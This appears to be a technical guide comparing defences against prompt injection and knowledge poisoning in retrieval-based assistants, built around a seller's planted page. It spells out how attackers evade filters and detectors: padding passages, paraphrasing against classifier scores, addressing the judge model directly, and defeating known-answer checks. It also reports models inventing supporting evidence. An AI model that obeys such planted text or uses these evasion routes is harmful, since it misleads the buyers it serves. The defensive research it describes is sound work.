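A wording rule can't detect a changed name unless the developer keeps a list of accepted brands. Luo and Chen tried a version that kept only brands the model could name without reading any pages. It removed 95% of the invented brands, but also 62–79% of the legitimate recommendations. Accepting only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages removed a similar share of legitimate recommendations. These filters also wouldn't help the purchasing assistant, because Tarrow is a real supplier and the false claim is about its certificate.

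A prompt telling models to be wary of unfamiliar brands made results worse, raising the average rate by 10.5 percentage points and the rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro by 44 points. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning made models consider a name they would otherwise have ignored. Two small models also did worse with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Putting pages from more controlled sites first lowered the rate for the six open models, but only from 50.4% to 42.1%.

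### Commands that lower a ranking

Some models react to a planted command by recommending the product less. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds, four of them about the brand Edifier, and changed one of the four. The table shows how often Edifier's product appeared in the top two recommendations, over 100 trials per condition for the first two models and 50 for the others.

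| Model | Original documents | Planted command | Persuasive claims without a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% |

The persuasive claims included an emotional story and an unfounded claim to be the top product. Their gains on Haiku and Sonnet were too large to be chance, but those on GPT-4o-mini and Opus could be. On Sonnet and Opus, a seller would do better with claims than with instructions even without a filter. An instruction filter on an assistant running either model would block the instructions, which hurt the seller's own product, and let through the claims that help it.

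Because of the same reaction, Tarrow's seller could make the assistant recommend Norvane less by posting a command to recommend Norvane as a comment on Norvane's own product page. Paeng describes this reverse attack as a possibility but did not test it on a live system. The effect varied by brand. When Paeng added persuasive claims and extra text to the command, recommendations of Edifier fell to zero on Opus and those of Apple fell by 34 points, but the 14-point fall for Samsung could be due to chance.

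For this problem, a filter should remove only the command from the page. That would restore the original document, and Opus recommended Edifier 54% of the time when given that document. The rate was 28% when Paeng replaced the whole document with a review of another brand.

Leaving the command in place and asking the model to disregard it didn't work. When Paeng had Opus check each document for injections, Opus found the command in every trial and said in 96% of them that it would judge the product on its merits, but it recommended Edifier in only 4% of trials.

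### Filters built for poisoned passages

Some filters are designed for false passages and don't depend on finding an instruction. They look for traces of the way an attacker wrote the passage. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that the passages from *PoisonedRAG* are dense with words from the question and the wanted answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model read each passage and draft an answer to the user's question. It then calculates:

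**density = occurrences in the passage of words that match the question or draft answer ÷ number of different words in the passage**

FilterRAG discards any passage with a density of 0.2 or more. On one collection of questions, it cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 87% to 3%. The system answered 81.8% of the questions correctly, close to the 83.3% it achieved with no false passages in its database.

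Rewording can change this property. Edemacu and colleagues count two words as a match if their vectors are similar enough. When they required identical words instead, 41.5% of the passages that FilterRAG kept were planted, up from 6.5%, and they note that attackers could then evade the filter by using synonyms. With the loosest matching, the filter kept no planted passages, but it also discarded legitimate ones, so correct answers fell to 49.7%.

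An attacker could also lower the density by adding unrelated text. Suppose a passage has 60 different words and 18 matching occurrences, for a density of 0.30. Adding 60 new words that match nothing lowers the density to 0.15, and the passage passes the filter with its false claim intact. The longer passage might rank lower in the search, however. Edemacu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. They tested only attacks in the style of *PoisonedRAG*, with equal numbers of planted and clean passages.

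Density doesn't directly depend on whether a page is true. If someone replaces one brand with another throughout a page, the small model will probably use the new brand in its draft answer, and the density will hardly change. A short, accurate specification sheet that directly answers the buyer's question could score higher than a long page with one false sentence about a certificate.

A second version of the filter adds other statistics, including perplexity, which Chang and colleagues showed an attacker can lower by repeating the planted text. *RevPRAG* (2024) avoids surface statistics by examining the model's internal activity as it answers. A developer who rents a commercial model doesn't have the access to that activity that this method requires.

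### Prompt injection or misinformation

Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because it relies on false knowledge instead of instructions. Luo and Chen make a similar distinction, since a model fooled by an invented brand is still doing the task the user gave it. A false certificate claim isn't an indirect prompt injection either, by the definition used for the valve page.

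One reason to treat such claims as a security problem anyway is that the attacker, the page and the result are the same as before, with Tarrow at the top of the table. Another is that models can add to the deception. Luo and Chen found that fooled models cited community recommendations and product tests that appeared nowhere in the altered pages, so a buyer sees more support for the claim than the seller wrote.

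Detecting an instruction and detecting a false claim require different evidence. A check can sometimes recognise an instruction without any information about valves, because a product page should not be directing the buyer's assistant. Recognising a false certificate claim requires information about who holds the certificate. If Tarrow really were the only certified supplier, the same sentence would be true, and the buyer would need it.

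Any filter that sees only the text gives the same result for two pages with identical wording, even if one is true and the other false. For claims that honest and dishonest sellers would word the same way, its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate. Domain camouflage makes an instruction harder to tell from the text around it, but a false claim may be worded exactly like a true one.

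Blocking every safety complaint would be dangerous because it would also remove genuine recall notices, including those that come from a single source. A text filter can still find the claims that most need checking. The developer could have it look for statements that would settle the comparison if true, such as a missing certificate, an exclusive approval or a dangerous defect, rather than for an official tone. The filter would leave matching passages in place, and their claims would be checked against sources outside the page. Zendel and colleagues tried something similar by instructing the model to require independent support before ruling out a provider on safety grounds.

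The developer should also report results for instructions and false claims separately. A filter that catches 95% of planted instructions may catch none of the false claims, and an average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the test contains.

The valve test needs different controls for false claims. The developer can run the comparison with the page unchanged, with general praise for Tarrow, and with the false certificate claim. A fourth run should use a true certificate claim in the same words, supported by the certifying body's own page. If the assistant gives the false claim as much weight as the true one, it isn't using the evidence that distinguishes them, and changing the phrase list won't fix that.

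## Choosing a detector that reads for meaning

Unlike a false certificate claim, a planted instruction can be recognised from the text alone. A semantic detector is meant to recognise the request to put Tarrow first however the seller words it. Developers can choose from four main kinds of semantic detector.

| Detector | What it does with a passage | What sets off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | computes a score from patterns in labelled examples | a score above a threshold |
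| Language model as judge | answers a question about the passage | an answer that the passage contains a planted instruction |
| Known-answer detection | does a simple test task with the passage attached | a wrong answer to the test task |
| Intent analysis | lists the instructions the assistant's model is about to follow | a listed instruction that came from retrieved text |

### Trained classifiers and attack-like words

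A fine-tuned classifier starts as a small language model that has already learned general patterns of language. Its maker collects texts, labels each one as an attack or harmless, and adjusts the model's weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The finished classifier estimates the probability that a passage is an attack, and the developer picks the threshold above which a passage is treated as one.

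This procedure doesn't guarantee that the classifier learns what makes a text an attack. If a few words separate the two groups of training examples well enough, the classifier can rely on those words, which makes it a surface filter even though nobody wrote a phrase list for it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five detectors for this fault using only harmless prompts, so every rejection in the table is a false alarm. One collection held about 4,000 ordinary prompts, and the other held 113 prompts that each contain three words common in attacks. These 113 prompts came from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that Li, Liu and colleagues introduced in *PIGuard*.

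| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-like words | Same prompts with the words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words may not explain all of the jump from 13.8% to 53.9% for ProtectAI v2, or from 9.1% to 58.5% for Lakera Guard, because those rates come from different sets of prompts, which may also differ in topic, length and style. Removing the words from the same prompts is a cleaner test, and it lowered rejection by 30.1 points for ProtectAI v2 and 10.9 points for Lakera Guard, or about 34 and 12 of the 113 prompts.

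The attack-like words explain most of the increase for ProtectAI v2 but only a small part of it for Lakera Guard, which still rejected nearly half of the prompts without them. Li and colleagues' removal test supports the claim that such words alone cause many false alarms, but not their stronger claim that a single inserted word causes a rise of 40 to 50 points. One of their examples is "override", which could cause problems for someone buying valves, since many valves have a manual override.

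### Why training favours shortcuts

The explanation offered for these errors is shortcut learning. Training lowers the average error on the labelled examples, and it does so with whatever feature is easiest to use. Li and colleagues write the condition for a shortcut as:

**I(surface feature; label) ≫ I(intent; label)**

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Taken literally, the condition can't hold for correctly labelled data, because if people label every text by its intent, intent predicts the label perfectly and no surface feature can do better. The argument needs only the weaker premise that a word can predict the label nearly as well as intent does while being much easier for a small model to learn.

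Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks, of which 950 contain a certain word, and 1,000 harmless texts, of which 10 contain it. Rejecting every text with that word gives the right answer 97% of the time, so a classifier can improve little by learning anything subtler. Adding 500 harmless texts that contain the word lowers the rule's accuracy to 78%, and the classifier then has to learn a better one.

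Corll's pairing of attacks with similar harmless texts follows this reasoning. It addresses false alarms on attack-like words, but the training set also needs attacks that lack those words. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes one way to produce them. A language model rewrites each planted instruction in a specified style without changing the requested action. The prompt forbids adding innocent-looking sentences around the instruction, so that only the style changes. A classifier trained on such rewrites is less likely to depend on any one phrasing, though an attacker can still use a style the rewrites don't cover.

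A model can also learn to use position in the prompt as a shortcut for spotting attacks. StruQ and SecAlign are defences that retrain the assistant's own model to resist planted commands, and their training examples often place the attack late in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave a Mistral model pairs of unrelated general-knowledge questions. The undefended model failed to answer the second question 2.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% after StruQ training and 89.6% after SecAlign training. The results for Llama 3 are similar but harder to interpret, because the second question sat in a field marked as input, separate from the user's message. These defences teach a model to give such fields less authority, so ignoring the question may have been partly the intended behaviour.

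### Mild instructions in ordinary text

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found the opposite error when testing ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 (86 million and 22 million parameters). Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then used the same threshold on short emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. Some instructions were to insert scams or misinformation, while others were to make a change that looks innocent, such as answering in another language or adding emoji. The request to rank Tarrow first resembles these milder ones.

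| Detector | Scams and misinformation missed | Mild instructions missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

At these rates, if a purchasing assistant reads ten harmless pages, ProtectAI v2 would block about four of them and the larger Prompt Guard one or two.

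Changing the threshold wouldn't make the classifiers reliable. When Biswas reset each one to flag 1% of the harmless documents, they missed 96% to 100% of the mild instructions. ProtectAI v2 tended to score documents with a mild planted instruction lower than clean ones.

To find out why, Biswas scored the same instructions alone and inside documents.

| Detector | Mild, alone | Mild, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
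|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction becomes an indirect injection when it is placed inside a document, so a good detector should score it higher there than on its own. ProtectAI v2's average score instead fell from 0.523 to 0.070. Length doesn't explain the drop, because the mild instruction scored 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around it but 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding. Ordinary surrounding text was enough to hide the instruction, even without domain camouflage, which adapts an instruction to its document.

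The larger Prompt Guard scored mild instructions near zero even when they appeared alone, and its scores rose mainly when the content was harmful. Scoring a page one sentence at a time might get around ProtectAI v2's weakness, at the risk of more false alarms, but it would not fix Prompt Guard's.

ProtectAI v2's average score of 0.070 doesn't show whether it missed most of the instructions. The average is above the detection threshold of 0.028, but a few high scores could raise it even if the rest were near zero. The test inputs, with a median of 19 tokens, were also much shorter than retrieved passages usually are. Since coherent text lowered ProtectAI v2's scores, longer passages would probably make its detection worse.

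Biswas ran the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 41% of them worked without any filter. In that unfiltered test, the attacks that the classifiers had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught. The overall success rate fell to 26% with ProtectAI v2 in place, 25% with the larger Prompt Guard and 40% with the smaller one.

Biswas also tested an attacker who could query the classifiers. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each of 91 instructions, and the attacker kept the one the classifier scored lowest. The miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt Guard and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI v2. But the paraphrases were also less effective as attacks. On the 3B version of Qwen2.5, the attack success rate fell from 38.5% to 15.4% for those chosen against Prompt Guard and to 19.8% for those chosen against ProtectAI v2.

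Effective success after rewriting was 15.4% and 16.5%. Multiplying the original miss rates by the original attack success gives about 23% and 25%, so rewriting made the attacker less successful overall, although Biswas presents the later figures as attacks newly created by rewriting. A more sensible attacker would keep only paraphrases that pass the classifier and still work, so the result is better evidence of how easily paraphrasing evades the classifiers than of how much an attacker can gain from it.

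### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can also give the passage to a general language model and ask whether it contains a planted instruction. The prompt explains what to look for and may include a few labelled examples. The developer can use the model's reply as the verdict, or get a score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

The prompt can contain detailed rules. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitor both the retrieved text and the assistant's response. Its rules state that planted instructions may blend into legitimate content, and that the monitor must report any it finds even if the assistant answered correctly. They also list a response that goes beyond the user's task as a sign of an injection. A supplier table with Tarrow at the top stays within the task, so the monitor would have to detect the valve page's injection from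 the retrieved text.

LLM judges seem less sensitive to single words than trained classifiers. When Biswas had Qwen2.5-7B judge the NotInject prompts, it flagged 2.9% of them, while the three classifiers flagged between 13% and 46%. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B rejected 7.1% of their 113 prompts and Mistral 7B rejected 2.7%, far fewer than ProtectAI v2 or Lakera Guard.

Judges raise few false alarms but miss many injections. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 0.1% of Biswas's harmless documents but missed 80.5% of the mild instructions. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 also had low false-alarm rates but missed most of the instructions planted in software installation guides. The study used a minimal prompt, so its figures are a lower bound on what such models can do. Better prompts may help, as a few examples helped Pai's Gemini detector. However, *You Told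 Me to Do It* warns that stricter checks would also flag more legitimate guides, which are full of commands, file paths and links.

Qwen2.5-7B's misses look easier to fix than the classifiers' because its threshold, set on standalone prompts, was far too strict for documents. The judge could mostly tell documents with mild planted instructions from clean ones. In random pairs of one planted and one clean document, it scored the planted one higher 91% of the time, compared with 42% for ProtectAI v2, which is worse than guessing. A developer who resets the threshold on real retrieved passages should catch more injections, although Biswas doesn't report how many more.

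A judge can also follow instructions in the text it is judging, the weakness Corll warned of. Biswas added a short message to about 210 attacks, telling the judge that the content was safe. Qwen2.5-7B then missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed, which raised its miss rate from 70.8% to 80.9%. With the same message added, ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard each caught more than 100 additional attacks, presumably because the message itself looked like an attack. Running a classifier alongside a judge could therefore stop attackers from getting past the judge just by addressing it, but it would also add the classifier's false alarms.

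### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a model's tendency to follow planted instructions to test for them. The developer picks a random string and asks a separate model to repeat it while ignoring the retrieved passage that follows. If the model returns the string, the passage counts as clean. If it returns anything else, it has probably followed an instruction in the passage. A refined version called DataSentinel trains the separate model to follow planted instructions more easily, so that fewer of them go undetected.

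Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that the method fails because of its structure. The test task and the passage are in the same prompt, so planted text can refer to the task. The check also depends on the model obeying the planted text, so the attacker can decide what the model returns, including the string that marks a passage as clean. The attacker doesn't need to know the string in advance, because the model can copy it from the prompt. The planted text only has to tell the model to pass the test if there is one and otherwise do what the attacker wants.

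Making the string longer or more random does not solve this problem, and DataSentinel's training makes it worse. The detector works only if its model sometimes follows planted text, because a model that never did would return the string for every passage and catch nothing. But the more readily the model follows planted text, the more control the attacker has over the verdict.

The descriptive valve page would probably pass the test even if the seller had never heard of it, because a remark about the usual order of suppliers gives a model nothing to act on while it repeats a string. The remark takes effect only later, when the assistant has to order the rows of a table.

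### Listing what the model is about to follow

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, try to find out which instructions the model is going to follow, because text that looks like an instruction does no harm if the model ignores it. They use "intent" to mean only that the model is going to follow an instruction. Their system, IntentGuard, works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and it has three steps.

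First, the system writes the opening words of the model's reasoning so that the model continues by listing the instructions it has been given. When the reasoning is about to end, the system inserts a request to revise the list. An example in the prompt shows a model picking up a hostile instruction halfway through and adding it to the revised list.

Next, the system looks for the source of each listed instruction. It slides a window along the input and compares the words in the window with the words of the instruction. A close enough match identifies the source.

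If that source is retrieved text, the system either asks the user to confirm or blanks out the matching words and runs the model again.

The list takes little extra computation because the model produces it in the same pass as its answer. This also checks the model that will act, in the same context, whereas a separate judge may respond to a text differently from the assistant.

Kang and colleagues tested the system against several attacks. In the strongest, called PAIR, a language model kept rewriting the planted text to get past the defence being tested. The table compares IntentGuard with PromptArmor, which uses the same language model as a judge. AgentDojo tests agents in simulated workplaces, and Mind2Web tests them on web tasks.

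| Test and model | Attack success with no defence | With a judge | With intent analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 73.1% | 67.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 100% | 67.2% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 72.6% | 66.1% | 10.9% |

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-32B, the judge cut the success rate of fixed attack templates from 46.8% to 25.9%. Most of that benefit disappeared on the same test when the attacker adapted.

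IntentGuard raised no false alarms on the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo or the 440 in Mind2Web. By the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 3% and 0.7%. The result also depends on what the tasks ask for, because IntentGuard treats every instruction from retrieved text as hostile. A request to work through the to-do items in an email would set it off unless the user marked the email as trusted.

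The lists were also incomplete. Under the PAIR attack on AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B followed 30.2% of the instructions in the test, and more than a third of those (10.9% of all the instructions) were missing from its list. An attacker who learns how to keep an instruction off the list has beaten the method, and attacks that Kang and colleagues didn't try might keep instructions off the list more often. They note that detectors based on a model's attention or internal activations have also proved vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

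Intent analysis looks promising for the valve page as posted, because a model about to obey the ranking sentence would have an instruction to list. The descriptive version is harder. The model might treat the remark about supplier order as a fact and list only the buyer's request for a comparison. If it did list the remark but reworded it as an instruction, the words might no longer match the page closely enough to trace. Kang and colleagues also tried matching by meaning instead of shared words. In their tests, this method gave nearly the same attack success and took about four times as long, but it may handle such rewording better.

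*Causal Armor* (Kim, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's next action instead of the list, checking whether the user's request is still the main reason for it. This should expose an agent that suddenly sends a file to a stranger, but it may not expose a biased table, because the buyer asked for a table.

### Why some tests find no misses

In Rahman and Kim's test, which contradicts most of the above, a dedicated detector caught every reworded variant and raised no false alarms. The same pages led agents to leak a secret token, in some cases in every trial, so rewordings that work on an agent don't necessarily get past a detector.

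Part of the explanation is probably that Rahman and Kim reworded their pages to persuade the agent and didn't use the detector's score to choose the wording. The results that look worst for detectors come from attackers who did use such feedback, as in Biswas's paraphrasing attack and the PAIR attack on the judge.

How well a detector works also depends on what the injection requests. A request to send a secret to an outside server is suspicious in almost any wording, and Ning and colleagues found that rewording stopped working for such requests. The larger Prompt Guard missed 22% of the scams and misinformation but 69% of the mild instructions. A request about table order is at the mild end, so Rahman and Kim's result is a poor guide to how the same detector would do on the valve page.

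Test pages can also resemble each other, or the detector's own examples, too closely, which can inflate its scores. Rahman and Kim's main variants all came from one original page. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector with a perfect F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, on a synthetic benchmark. Its F1 score fell to zero on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased instructions. Combined with another detector and a set of regular expressions, it reached a detection rate of 73.3% and an F1 score of 0.815, which corresponds to catching 22 of the 30 planted documents and falsely flagging 2 of the 20 clean ones (10%).

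A similar overlap can be built into a detector. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) combines ten regular expressions with a comparison of meaning:

**score = 0.5 × (1 if any pattern matches, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × highest similarity to an example sentence**

The eight example sentences are paraphrases of the five kinds of attack in the paper's own test, so success on that test shows little about new attacks. Under the formula, a reworded instruction that matches no pattern can never score above 0.5, even if it means exactly the same as one of the examples. With a threshold above 0.5, the detector can therefore flag only text that matches a pattern, just like a surface filter.

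These explanations are compatible, but no published test separates them. A useful experiment would take Rahman and Kim's detector and pages, replace the request for the token with a request to reorder a table, and measure detection. It would then let an attacker rewrite both sets of pages using the detector's score as feedback. If detection fell when the request changed, the detector had been relying on the request's harmfulness. If it fell only after the attacker's rewriting, the detector could still be useful against sellers who have no access to it.

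### What to check before choosing

Published scores can narrow the choice, but the developer has to test the remaining candidates on passages the assistant retrieves. *PARSE* (2026) found that results on synthetic documents did not predict results on real professional ones. On the real documents, filtering with Llama Guard cut the system's usefulness by 27 percentage points, to 64.8%.

The developer should add texts with attack-like words, such as manuals for valves with an override, to the genuine notices and buying guides already among the harmless controls. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) reports that one of its filters dropped 4 of 186 harmless passages (2.2%) that are easy to mistake for attacks. With so few passages, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 5%. The paper also warns that the false-alarm rate reported for its trained word-based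 classifier is too low, because the harmless passages used to train and test it came from the same eight templates. Since planted pages are rare, a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate can make the alarms too unreliable to act on.

The planted test passages should contain mild requests and be embedded in full-length text, so that the developer can see whether the detector tends to score them above the clean ones. If it does, as Biswas's judge did, the detector may need only a threshold chosen on these passages. Otherwise, no threshold will help and the developer should drop the detector.

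As in Pai's study, having someone review borderline scores would not catch the missed attacks. In Biswas's tests, those attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, so they looked like the safest passages. A vendor's calibration figure can hide such misses. Calibration error measures how far a detector's scores are from the true share of attacks, usually averaged over all texts. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N texts, those misses add at most m/N to the error, which is tiny when attacks are rare. On the scam documents, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone, so the developer should ask for the error on attacks alone.

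The tester who rewrites pages to get past the phrase list should also try to get rewritten pages past the detector, and should be able to see its scores. If the detector is a judge model, the tester should also try text addressed to the judge.

Access and speed rule out some options. Intent analysis requires control over the model's reasoning, which developers have if they run an open model but often lack if they rent a commercial one. Classifiers are fast enough to check every passage, but ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time. Developers must therefore split longer pages, which may separate the parts of an instruction. A judge is slower, but it can run once, when the developer adds a page to the index.

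For the purchasing assistant, the best candidate to test first is a language model judge with a threshold set on real product pages. Intent analysis is worth adding if the assistant runs on an open reasoning model. The argument by Choudhary and colleagues is reason enough to leave out known-answer detection. The developer should also run the existing phrase list on the same pages, because a trained detector may not improve on it, as in the contract study by Heimann and colleagues. A semantic detector is worth using only if it catches reworded pages that the list misses and that change the table.

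## Judging a passage by its source

A seller can reword the valve page every week, but the page stays on a trade directory where any registered seller can post. None of the detectors compared so far uses that fact. A provenance check starts from such facts and treats any statement on the page about its own origin as a claim to verify.

### The site that posed as DeBank

DeBank is a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake DeBank website whose address had the same name but ended in .auction instead of .com. The fake site's structured data, a block of code that helps search engines classify a page, named DeBank's real domain as the publisher. Hidden text instructed language models to treat the fake site as the verified one and rank it first. SC Media adds that the text listed false signs of trust, including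 a user score of 9.9 out of 10.

Zscaler, a security company, asked an agent running on 26 models which addresses were trusted for DeBank, and varied the pages the agent received.

| Pages supplied | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| Fake site alone | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Fake site and other web pages, without the official site | 1 (GPT-5.4) |
| Fake site and the official site | 0 |

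The difference between one model in 26 and none is too small to prove that the official site helped, and Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model. Zscaler's explanation is still plausible, because a model that sees both sites can compare their addresses, while a model that sees only the fake site has just that site's claims to go on. The prompt also directly asked the models to judge the addresses, and an assistant asked only for the login page might not compare them.

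A short program could have caught the mismatch between the domain that served the page and the domain named as its publisher. That check would raise false alarms on honest pages, such as a news site's copy of an agency's article. An attacker could also avoid it by not naming a publisher. A safer check compares the page's domain with the developer's own list of official domains, because text in a retrieved page can't change that list.

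### What a system can establish for itself

Four facts about a passage are worth recording. A page can imitate each of them in its own text.

| Fact | How the system establishes it | What a page can offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | reads the address it reached after any redirects | a publisher's name in the text or metadata |
| Signature | checks the text with a key obtained elsewhere | a seal or reference number |
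| Write access | looks up who can post in that part of the site | a byline or job title |
| Last change | compares the text with a stored copy | a printed date |

A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. Few ordinary web pages carry one, so signatures are more useful for a firm's internal documents. An encrypted connection to a website proves less, because it confirms only the site's domain. The owner of a look-alike domain can get a valid certificate for it.

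Write access can differ within a single page. Norvane's staff write the description on its product page, but any visitor can write a comment below it. A single record for the whole page would give the comment the same standing as the description.

For an assistant with its own index, the developer could record and carry these facts as follows:

1. Save the final address, the time and a hash of the text, which is a short code that changes if the text does.
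2. Separate the parts of the page that different people can write, and only then split it into passages.
3. Copy the record to every passage, in fields of its own outside the text.
4. After a search, look up the record of each passage and have a program write a short label from it.
5. Remove anything in the passage that imitates such a label.

Systems often lose the record at the fourth step, when a vector search returns text without its origin. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for research on retrieval that preserves this record. It also recommends that the application label untrusted content, since a model can't reliably infer from the formatting which text is data. The fifth step guards against forged labels like those that led DeepSeek V4 Pro to leak a credential in Zhu's tests.

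An assistant that searches the live web can make the same record when it fetches a page. But it has no earlier copy to compare the page with, so it can't tell whether someone added the ranking sentence yesterday.

The record can also affect which passages the search returns. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its source:

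**ranking score = similarity × reliability**

In an invented example, the directory page has a similarity of 0.90 and a source reliability of 0.5, while Norvane's own page has a similarity of 0.70 and a source reliability of 0.9. The directory page ranks first on similarity alone, but Norvane's page ranks first on the combined score, 0.63 to 0.45. The paper tests the method against injected documents only under narrow conditions. The result depends on who sets the reliability scores and whether they score a whole site or smaller parts of it.

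### Marking retrieved text

Once the system has the record, it still has to show the model which text came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Each changes the retrieved text and explains the change in the system prompt.

Delimiting puts a marker before and after the passage. Datamarking replaces every space in the passage with an unusual character, so the mark appears throughout. Encoding converts the passage into a format such as Base64, which the model must decode.

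The researchers tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted command to ignore the task and return a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting cut attack success from about 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. In a question-answering task, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo with datamarking, and 1.0% of the time on GPT-4.

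Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so part of its apparent resistance to injections may have come from failing to read the text. GPT-4 kept most of its accuracy with encoded text. Datamarking did not measurably lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard benchmarks. Hines and colleagues recommend against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the markers can write a closing one and continue outside the marked area.

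All of these models date from 2023, and every attack was a variation on one stock command. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later paper from Google, suggests that this matters. The system it describes inserted a mark every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The defence worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack, which made the model less likely to read them as a command.

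If that explanation holds generally, spotlighting has the same weakness as a phrase list, because a reworded instruction may have no trigger words to break. Hines and colleagues put their marks between words and leave the words whole, so the explanation may apply less to their version.

### Training a model to respect the marks

In a prompt, a developer can only ask a model to respect the boundary between instructions and retrieved data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to do so. Its system takes the developer's instruction and the retrieved data as two separate inputs. A program joins them with reserved separators and deletes any copies of those separators from the data. This blocks attacks in which planted text imitates the end of one task and the start of another.

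The researchers then fine-tune the model on two kinds of example. In ordinary examples, only the instruction part contains an instruction. In the others, the data contains an extra instruction, and the correct response ignores it.

After this training, attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time on Llama and Mistral models. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the training cut the success rate from 97% to 9% for an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the text, but only from 97% to 58% for one that uses the target model's gradients to choose its characters. A seller on a trade directory couldn't run the gradient attack on a commercial model, which doesn't expose its gradients, but could run it on an open one.

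*SecAlign* (2024) changes the training by pairing each contaminated input with two responses, one to the developer's instruction and one to the planted instruction, and raising the probability of the first relative to the second. In one example, the task is to write a program that checks for prime numbers, and the planted text is a question about whether dinosaurs exist. A program can build these examples by joining existing texts, so nobody has to label them. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign stops nearly all of the gradient attacks that defeated StruQ, but the paper also reports breaking defences of this kind with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

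About 90% of SecAlign's training examples add a plain instruction to the data. This probably teaches the model to ignore an explicit request for a ranking, but it gives the model less practice with the descriptive valve page, which only remarks on the usual order of suppliers. The training can't teach a model to ignore every statement in a document, because the assistant needs the prices it contains. Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that a model may also learn to ignore whatever comes late in the prompt, whatever its source.

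### Whether models go by the mark or the style

Chat models receive their input in sections called roles, with tags that show whether text comes from the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool. A retrieved web page usually arrives under the tool tag. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine how a model represents the text internally.

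The researchers wrapped identical copies of neutral web text in each of five role tags and recorded the model's internal activity. They used these recordings to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates which role a piece of text has. Because the copies differed only in their tags, the probe could not learn the style of any role.

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation under the user tag. The style of the text influenced the probe far more than the tags did.

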